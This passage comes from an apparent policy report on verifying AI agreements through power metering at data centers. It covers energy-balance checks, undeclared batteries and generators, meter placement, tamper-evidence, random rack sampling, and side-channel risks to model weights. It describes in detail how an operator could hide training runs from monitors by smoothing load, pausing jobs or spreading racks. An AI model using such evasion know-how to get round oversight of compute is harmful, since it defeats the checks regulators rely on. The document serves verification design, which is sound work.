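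*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid relying on the manufacturer's telemetry. Its method gives the GPU timed puzzles, on the principle that other work on the chip slows the answers. The paper doesn't claim that this gives cryptographic proof. Kimpson and colleagues object that such puzzles still run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

### Finding undeclared feeds and storage

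*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that inspections may be necessary to rule out hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors would start from the site's wiring diagram and follow the conductors from each meter to the racks, looking for other supplies that join along the way. These could include reserve feeds that take over when a switchboard fails, which are legitimate but need to be metered.

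The paper also suggests checking the measured power against the site's cooling equipment and the heat that it gives off. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use becomes heat, and the operator has to remove it whichever cable brought it in. The heat carried away by a liquid is

Q = m × c × ΔT

where m is the mass that flows each second, c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, and ΔT is the rise in temperature. Removing 100 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2,400 kg of water per second. If the temperature rise is uncertain by 0.2°C, the heat is uncertain by 2%, or 2 MW (calculated). That is coarser than a good power meter, and the thermometers and flow meters need protecting too. But the method can expose a feed that bypasses every electrical meter on the site.

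Undeclared storage is harder to find because it doesn't change the average power. An agreement could require operators to declare every battery and capacitor bank above a certain size, along with its converter's power rating. Inspectors who found an undeclared one could then report a violation without proving what it was for. This rule suits site batteries and battery shelves in racks, which are large enough to see. Capacitors inside a power supply can't be seen from outside, so inspectors would have to compare part numbers and open or scan a sample of the power supplies.

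A step test gives some evidence of whether anything between the load and the meter is smoothing the power draw, without opening any equipment. The operator abruptly switches on a large load while the verifier watches the meter. If only ordinary power supplies lie between the load and the meter, nearly all of the change should appear within about 50 milliseconds. If there is a filter with a 10-second time constant, less than 10% of the change appears in the first second.

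There appears to be no published trial of such a test for verification, and an operator who knows that a test is coming can evade it by leaving the battery idle. Verifiers could therefore also watch how the reading responds when ordinary jobs start and stop. A gradual change could indicate hidden storage, but it isn't proof, because some racks are designed to raise and lower their power slowly.

### The energy balance check

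Two meters and a battery meter can check one another. If a site battery is the only declared storage between the grid-side meter and the facility meter, the unexplained energy over any period is

D = E_grid − E_battery − E_facility − E_loss

E_grid and E_facility are the totals on the two main meters, and E_battery is the net energy flowing into the battery at its connection. E_loss is the verifier's estimate of energy lost in the equipment between the meters. If the site is honest, the meters are perfect, and the loss estimate is correct, then D = 0.

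A positive result means energy entered this part of the site but the facility meter didn't record it. The energy might have gone to undeclared chips connected between the meters, or the facility meter might be reading low. A negative result suggests that an undeclared generator or cable is supplying power between the meters, or that the grid-side meter is reading low.

Consider a site where the facility meter reads 100 MW on average. The verifier assumes that each meter may be wrong by 0.5% and uses the loss ranges from the first section, 2–3% in site distribution and 2–4% in the UPS. The equipment between the meters then loses 4.1–7.4 MW when delivering 100 MW, so the verifier uses the midpoint of 5.8 MW, with an error of 1.6 MW either way. The battery takes in 200 MWh and returns 180 MWh each day, an assumed efficiency of 90%. The calculation leaves out cooling and lighting, which would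 need their own meters.

| Source of uncertainty | Average power | Energy over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-side meter | 0.53 MW | 384 MWh |
| Facility meter | 0.50 MW | 360 MWh |
| Battery meter | 0.08 MW | 57 MWh |
| Losses between the meters | 1.63 MW | 1,176 MWh |
| Total, if all the errors add up | 2.7 MW | 1,977 MWh |

An honest site could therefore show a discrepancy of up to 2.7 MW. Errors in the other direction might help an operator hide a load or source, so the check is certain to expose only one larger than about 5.5 MW, twice that discrepancy. That is enough power for 42 racks of 130 kW each, or roughly 3,000 GPUs.

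The losses are the biggest problem, but inspectors can measure them. If they knew the losses exactly, the honest limit would fall to 1.1 MW, and the check would certainly expose anything above 2.2 MW, or about 17 racks. A hidden group of eight racks could still go undetected. An undeclared 10 MW generator between the meters would be obvious even without exact loss figures.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because constant errors accumulate as fast as the hidden energy does. The battery meter shortens the check from weeks to a day or less, because the verifier no longer has to wait for the battery's unknown charge to become a small share of the total energy.

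Comparing the meters with each other would also make the check more sensitive. If inspectors recorded the normal difference between the two main meters when they knew no hidden load was connected, and the meters then stayed stable to within 0.1%, the meters' contribution to the error would fall from about 1 MW to about 0.2 MW. But if a hidden load was in fact running during the comparison, the verifier would subtract it from every later result, as with a contaminated reference recording.

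On-chip telemetry is too imprecise to replace one of these meters. Kimpson and colleagues used a 5% tolerance for it, which Nvidia documented for the power readings of much older chips. If GPUs account for 70 MW of the load, a 5% error is 3.5 MW, about three times the combined error of the three meters.

The check tests only the stretch between the meters. If a hidden cable supplies power downstream of both, they read low by about the same amount and D stays near zero. D also stays near zero if both meters read low by the same percentage. Hidden capacitors in the racks don't affect the result either.

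A hidden battery between the meters also returns most of the energy it takes in, so it barely changes the monthly total. But if the meters' clocks agree, the verifier can calculate the balance for every reading instead of for a whole month. If the hidden battery removes a 30 MW swing from the upstream supply, the full swing appears in the unexplained power. A 0.5% calibration error in the facility meter would produce a swing of only 0.15 MW there, so the verifier could easily tell the two apart.

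### Guarding each placement

How well these protections work depends on who can reach the meter and how often. The device counts in the next table come from the layout of Meta's 150 MW site, and the grid-side entry assumes a site has only a few connections. The other entries are judgements based on how such equipment is normally used.

| Placement | Devices to guard | Who has routine access | How often repairs disturb the seals | What an inspector can check by eye |
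|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-side meter | One or a few | Utility staff and high-voltage electricians | Rarely | Incoming lines, generators, battery containers |
| Facility meters | About 60 main switchboards | The operator's electricians | During planned maintenance | Cables and reserve feeds, where they are not under floors or in closed ducts |
| Rack meters | About 2,300 racks | Data center technicians | Often, if the meter is inside the rack | Supply cables and battery shelves, but not capacitors inside power supplies |
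| Per-accelerator sensors | Up to 83,000 | Technicians with the server open, and the manufacturer | With almost any repair to the server | Very little |

The grid-side meter is the easiest to guard because it can stand in a locked enclosure in a fenced substation, and few people have a reason to open it. Its main weakness is that the operator has many places to add a generator or a battery among the equipment downstream, so even a well-guarded meter can give poor evidence of how much power the chips use.

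Facility meters are few enough for inspectors to examine every seal on each visit. Inspectors also have less equipment to search downstream of the meters, because the site battery, UPS and generators are all upstream. They would concentrate on cables that enter a hall by another route, including any from a neighbouring hall.

The best way to protect a rack's meter may be to install it outside the rack. If technicians opened each rack once a month (an assumed rate), they would break seals inside 2,300 racks about 77 times a day, too often for anyone to investigate each break. If the meter were instead on the cable or panel that feeds the rack, its seal would stay intact through most repairs. A meter on the internal direct-current bus has to be inside the rack, so each repair would need a witness, a camera recording or a new seal.

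*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes routine inspection of a random sample of enclosures. The sample size needed depends on how many meters the operator has altered. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered meter among 2,300 racks, inspectors need to check 33 racks if the operator has altered 200 meters, 280 if it has altered 23, and 717 if it has altered only 8 (calculated, assuming that inspectors always recognise a broken seal). Sampling can therefore deter a large hidden run with few inspections, but finding a small one takes many more.

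Sensors at the accelerator are the hardest to protect. As calculated earlier, extra capacitors storing a third of a joule could flatten a kilohertz signal, and an inspector would struggle to spot them on a crowded board. Inspectors could compare a sample of boards with a trusted one, using X-rays if necessary. A sensor that the manufacturer builds into the board would be harder for technicians to move, but its readings would need all the protections of attested telemetry.

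Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe owned by the verifier would need tamper-resistant mechanisms and probably continuous monitoring on site. Cameras could do some of the monitoring, but they would need tamper-evident housings, and someone would have to review the recordings whenever a technician opened a server. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access, such as data center inspections, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready yet.

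## Which placements inspectors would need

A verifier would normally start with meters at the edge of a site and move them closer to the chips only as far as the site's energy storage makes necessary. Each move inward requires more meters and more access to the operator's equipment, and it carries a greater risk of exposing the operator's secrets.

A hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators, 72 to a rack, would have 1,389 racks and draw about 181 MW in total, at 130 kW per rack. If its main switchboards were like Meta's, each could supply 20 racks, and the site would need about 70 switchboards. All figures for this site are calculated, and those about detection are rough estimates because they use the same modelled swings as before, a 30% drop once a second against deliberately noisy serving.

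### Sites with no storage

Almost every large site has a UPS, so "no storage" here means that nothing charges and discharges in time with the load. At such a site, inspectors can identify the kind of work from one meter on the site's own grid connection, if it takes about four readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. They can total the energy from the same meter, plus a meter on any generator.

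If a hidden run occupied 5% of the racks, about 5,000 accelerators, while the other racks served users independently, its rhythm would have roughly eight times the spectral power of the serving noise around it, so the line tracker should find it. A run on 1% of the racks would have about a third of the noise's spectral power, and the tracker would probably miss it. Runs of a few thousand chips matter because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

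Facility meters would find smaller runs only if the operator kept the training racks together. Fourteen training racks behind one switchboard would dominate its reading. If the operator spread them across 14 switchboards, each also feeding 19 serving racks, the noise would again hide the training run's power rhythm, and inspectors would need rack meters to find the run.

Even when the meter detects a training job, it can't show whether an agreement permits that job, and the total energy it records limits the number of operations only loosely. Both limitations apply to runs of any size.

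### Sites with only a large battery

When a battery smooths the load, a grid-side meter isn't reliable on its own. Adding a synchronised meter on the battery's connection lets the verifier calculate how much power the site is using. These two meters, plus one on each generator, are therefore the least intrusive set that works. They show what kind of work is running about as well as one meter does at a site without storage, and they give a good energy total within a day.

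The alternative, using the 70 facility meters, requires access to more of the site but depends on fewer assumptions. If the operator had a second, undeclared battery near the grid connection, the calculated load would be wrong, but the facility meters would still be accurate. A verifier could combine the two approaches by keeping the pair of meters permanently installed and moving a few portable instruments between switchboards. A rhythm in power draw that appeared at a switchboard but not in the calculated load would suggest hidden storage.

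### Sites with storage in the racks

Rack storage barely affects the monthly energy total, so facility meters can still measure it. Identifying the kind of work is harder. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that storage inside the racks means the meter must be closer to the chips than their method assumes. How much closer depends on the storage. The capacitors in a GB300 rack would let nearly half of a one-second power swing reach the rack's input, so meters outside the racks may be enough. A rack battery can remove almost all of the swing, and the verifier would then need sensors on the direct-current bus between the battery and the servers.

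Fitting bus sensors to all 1,389 racks would be very intrusive. The least intrusive set is probably facility meters to measure energy use, plus bus sensors in a random sample of racks to identify the kind of work. A run that used none of the sampled racks would stay hidden.

### Sites with storage on the boards

Moving the meter closer to the chips stops helping when the extra storage is next to them. A few small capacitors could hide the fast changes in power that a coil on a server's supply cable picks up, but they couldn't hide a one-second cycle. The meter is therefore better placed upstream, on the rack's bus, or at the rack's input if the rack has no storage of its own. A slow sensor there would still record the cycle, and facility meters would again provide the energy total. The verifier would lose the fast changes that distinguish one phase of training from another, which would make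 disguised jobs somewhat harder to recognise.

An operator could in principle fit supercapacitors large enough to flatten the slow cycle too. A run on 5,000 accelerators would require them on about 2,500 two-GPU boards, and inspectors who opened a sample of servers would probably notice them. If inspectors missed them, no accessible meter would show the rhythm. Power measurements could then show only how much energy the servers used, and the verifier would need another method to learn what kind of work they did.

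### Comparing the placements

The table assumes that each meter takes 20 four-byte readings per second. Each coil covers a tray of four GPUs and takes 38,000 two-byte readings per second.

| Placement | What it reveals | Storage that defeats it | Sampling needed | Devices and data per day | Exposure to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-side meter | Large training runs, total energy | Site battery, or smoothing in the racks | About 4 per second | 1 or a few, 7 MB each | Low for the meter, high for the equipment behind it |
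| Meter on the site battery | The rhythm that the battery removes, stored energy | Any store it doesn't cover | Same, synchronised with the grid-side meter | 1 or a few, 7 MB each | Low |
| Facility meters | Runs grouped behind one switchboard, energy of the halls | Rack storage | About 4 per second | 70, 0.5 GB in all | Moderate |
| Rack meters on the input | Small runs, and racks that move in step | Rack batteries, less so GB300 capacitors | About 4 per second, with a common clock | 1,389, 9.6 GB in all | Moderate if outside the rack |
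| Rack meters on the bus | The same, behind rack storage | Supercapacitors on the boards | Same, with a sensor that registers slow current | 1,389, 9.6 GB in all | High, since repairs disturb them |
| Coils on server supplies | Phases of a training step, but no energy total | Small capacitors after the coil | Tens of thousands per second | 25,000, 164 TB in all | Very high |
| On-chip telemetry | Type of work on each chip, approximate energy | Very little, but the operator can forge it | Once per second | Built into 100,000 chips, 0.3 TB in all | Very high without attestation |

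A day's readings from all the rack meters would fit on a cheap memory card. But at the 10 million readings per second that Gargiulo and Kulp used for their main recordings, 25,000 coils would produce 43 petabytes a day. If each sensor calculated the 30 features their classifier needs and kept only those, the site's daily total would fall to about 52 GB.

Installation is a bigger obstacle than data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that measuring a whole data center may take only a few standard electricity meters. Measuring each chip precisely might require redesigning servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply, which could take millions of devices worldwide. The paper suggests one sensor per rack as a compromise for a verifier who can accept larger errors.

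### Checking racks at random

A verifier doesn't have to examine every rack to have a good chance of finding hidden work. If a share p of the racks runs it and inspectors check n racks at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding hidden work, inspectors need 59 checks if 5% of the racks run it, and about 300 if 1% do. Fifty-nine racks are about 4% of the site's total. In the 1% case, 267 checks would be enough at this site if inspectors never checked the same rack twice.

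The calculation assumes that inspectors always judge a rack correctly. If they recognised hidden work only half the time, they would need 119 checks instead of 59. False alarms cause more trouble, because with a 1% false-alarm rate per check, 59 checks at a compliant site would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time, and 300 checks would almost always produce one. If the day-long test described earlier achieved its false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 at each rack, those chances would fall to about 6% for 59 checks and 26% for 300.

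It also assumes that the operator can't move work after learning which racks the inspectors are watching. Ten portable meters moved every day would complete 60 checks in six days and 300 in a month, but the operator would see where they were and could keep its hidden jobs elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes measuring either at random times or so often that slowing the chips before each measurement would be impractical for the operator.

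One way to meet the assumption is to put a sealed meter on every rack and have the inspectors choose racks at random after the recording has finished. The operator then can't change what the chosen meters recorded. This gives up the hardware savings, since the site needs all 1,389 meters. But the verifier still examines far less data, and the operator reveals the detailed behavior of only a few racks.

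Sampling is a poor way to measure the size of a run. If 5% of the racks are training, a sample of 59 racks will contain about three of them. But finding three is consistent with about 1% to 14% of the site's racks training, or roughly 15 to 196 racks. Inspectors would have to read many more meters to learn how large the run was.

### What the readings could give away

Operators have good reason to resist fast sensors near their chips, because attackers use the same kind of measurement to steal secrets. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, explains that a power trace can show where one layer of a neural network ends and the next begins. An attacker who statistically analyzes many traces can also extract weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or parts of the model's input.

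*Kraken* (Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) targets weights through a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The attacker picks a calculation that combines a secret weight with a known input, lists the weight's possible values and predicts the power draw for each. The value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably correct.

User data may be at risk as well. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns extracting prompts and answers from language models on small local devices. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work that reconstructs users' text from the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Most of these attacks target a particular device, model or kind of leak, so they don't show that a verifier's coil could copy a frontier model by measuring a shared server supply. Still, they explain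 why an operator would want more than the verifier's word that the coil can't do this.

The most direct way to protect a company's secrets is to limit how much data the meters collect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion bits. A meter that records 20 four-byte readings per second would take about 400 years to produce that many bits, while a coil recording 10 million readings per second would take 14 hours (both calculated). These times assume that every recorded bit reveals one bit of the model, and real readings reveal much less. Limiting data protects weights better than it protects small secrets, because a prompt is only a few hundred bytes, and even a slow meter can easily show when a company starts a training run and roughly how large it is.

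A classifier that uses a coil's readings works nearly as well at 38,000 readings per second as at higher rates, so a verifier could filter out faster changes in the signal before storing it. There appears to be no published test of how much secret information would remain in the filtered data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes stronger remedies. The operator could physically restrict how much data leaves a measuring device, or keep the device disconnected from any network. The sealed computer described earlier could release only "pass" or "fail", so its output could carry very little stolen information. The operator could also guard the room around that computer, control its outside connections and search people as they leave. If the operator knew in advance which tests the verifier would run, it could work out the expected answer and check that nothing had been added to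 the output.

The tracker responds to some innocent rhythms, so a "fail" can be wrong. If only the verdict is shared, neither side could settle a dispute about it without looking at the recording. An agreement would need a procedure for opening the disputed minutes, perhaps at reduced resolution, while keeping the rest sealed.

### Rules for the storage itself

An agreement could also put conditions on the storage. The declaration requirement discussed earlier would be the least disruptive and would show inspectors where to put their meters. A requirement to meter the storage itself would suit only large batteries with a few connections.

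The strongest rule would require the operator to switch off smoothing for a supervised test. The test could be short, because an unconcealed run could trigger an alarm within ten minutes. But an operator with enough notice could pause its hidden run, and would lose only 0.7% of its time by pausing for ten minutes a day. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the moment at random and give less notice than the operator needs to stop a job cleanly. A meter on the battery would also help, because it would record whether the battery was charging and discharging in a rhythm just before the test began.

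A grid company is unlikely to accept the test, because it would expose the grid to swings of 54 MW every second if the whole example site were training. The part of the swing at 1 Hz would be about 31 MW, three times Southern Company's limit. A site that only serves users would cause much smaller fluctuations, about 2 MW on average even with noisy serving. The danger therefore arises mainly when the site is training, which is what the test is meant to detect. The test could also shut down a site with its own generators, which may depend on the battery to keep running.

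Several changes would make the test safer:

- The battery could stay connected and ready for a power cut while its controller merely stopped responding to the load.
- The operator could reduce the smoothing gradually, and the inspectors could end the test as soon as a rhythm appeared.
- Where the storage is in the racks, the operator could switch off smoothing behind one switchboard at a time. Twenty racks in training would swing by only 0.8 MW.

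Capacitors built into a power supply may have no off switch, so inspectors might have to replace the power supplies in a few racks with ordinary ones.

A permanent limit on smoothing might be simpler than switching it off. An agreement could bar the operator from smoothing much more than the grid code requires, which would leave enough of a large run's power fluctuations for a grid-side meter to detect. No published proposal appears to include such a rule. The rule would also need an exception for sites where the hardware smooths more than the operator wants.

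### Metering among the other methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, checking that the models have the required properties, ruling out undeclared work at known data centers, and ruling out hidden data centers. Power meters help only with undeclared work at known data centers.

The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, power meters and other analog sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. To cover all four tasks with the sensor layer, the verifier would also need to re-run samples of the declared work, test declared models on separate secured computers, and track chips from the factory until their destruction.

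Recognising training in a power trace is a form of workload classification, which the paper rates as a supplementary method, too coarse to complete any of the four tasks. It uses the meters mainly for compute accounting, which means checking that declared work explains nearly all of the chips' use.

In the simplest version, the meters only have to show how many hours the chips were busy. The verifier compares that with the hours the declared work should have needed:

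chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that useful work achieves. The example site has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its declared work kept every chip busy at 40% utilisation, but the verifier thought 50% was achievable, the verifier could account for only 57.6 million chip-hours. The other 14.4 million might have gone to hidden work or been lost to inefficient software. If the verifier instead assumed 40% and the operator secretly reached 50%, the operator could hide 14.4 million chip-hours of work without creating a discrepancy.

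Batteries hardly affect this method, because they can't make busy chips look idle for days. The weak point is the estimate of utilisation, which can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to the paper. The paper suggests combining the count with a check of the work's physical signature, since unexpectedly efficient software might also draw power in an unexpected pattern.

Inspectors could also monitor network traffic, which a battery can't smooth. A tap that records a random sample of the data passing between servers could reveal training even when the power is flat. But the strongest taps would require new hardware beside the chips, and the verifier couldn't interpret encrypted traffic without the key. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the network itself. In their example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow connection to the rest of the site, enough to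 carry answers to users but too slow for the results that chips exchange in training. The example site would have about 780 such groups. This would make a large synchronous training run impractical whatever batteries the operator owned, although a small run could still fit inside one group.

People are another source of evidence. Installing secret energy storage takes suppliers, electricians and engineers, and hiding a training job takes researchers and cluster managers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Verifiers could meet these kinds of workers regularly, in a building the operator doesn't control. A state might still limit knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal group, and the paper notes that AI could reduce the number of people needed.

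### How far to rely on power

The case for power measurement is mostly practical. A verifier can own the meter, fit it to an existing site and read it without trusting the chip's maker or the operator's software. A slow meter also reveals fewer secrets than almost any other useful instrument. To evade even an imperfect meter, a violator must buy equipment, involve more people or accept slower training.

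Energy totals alone rule out little hidden computation. In their study of covert computation, Kimpson and colleagues note that a US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose their single-chip results held for each of 100,000 A100s. If inspectors had only a meter and a check of the number format, the energy record couldn't rule out hidden work that reached this threshold in about a month. Under the study's most restrictive assumptions, reaching it would take about 1.7 years. Both times are calculated from the A100's published top speed, and newer, faster chips would need less time.

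The evidence on rhythms has a different weakness, since it comes mainly from simulated sites without large batteries and covers only synchronous training.

Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods are years away from being ready. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, operators will likewise probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The paper describes external sensors as most suitable where a verifier can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. That is most likely in the early years of an agreement, because developers need less computation over time to reach a given capability, so the share that a meter can't account for becomes more dangerous.
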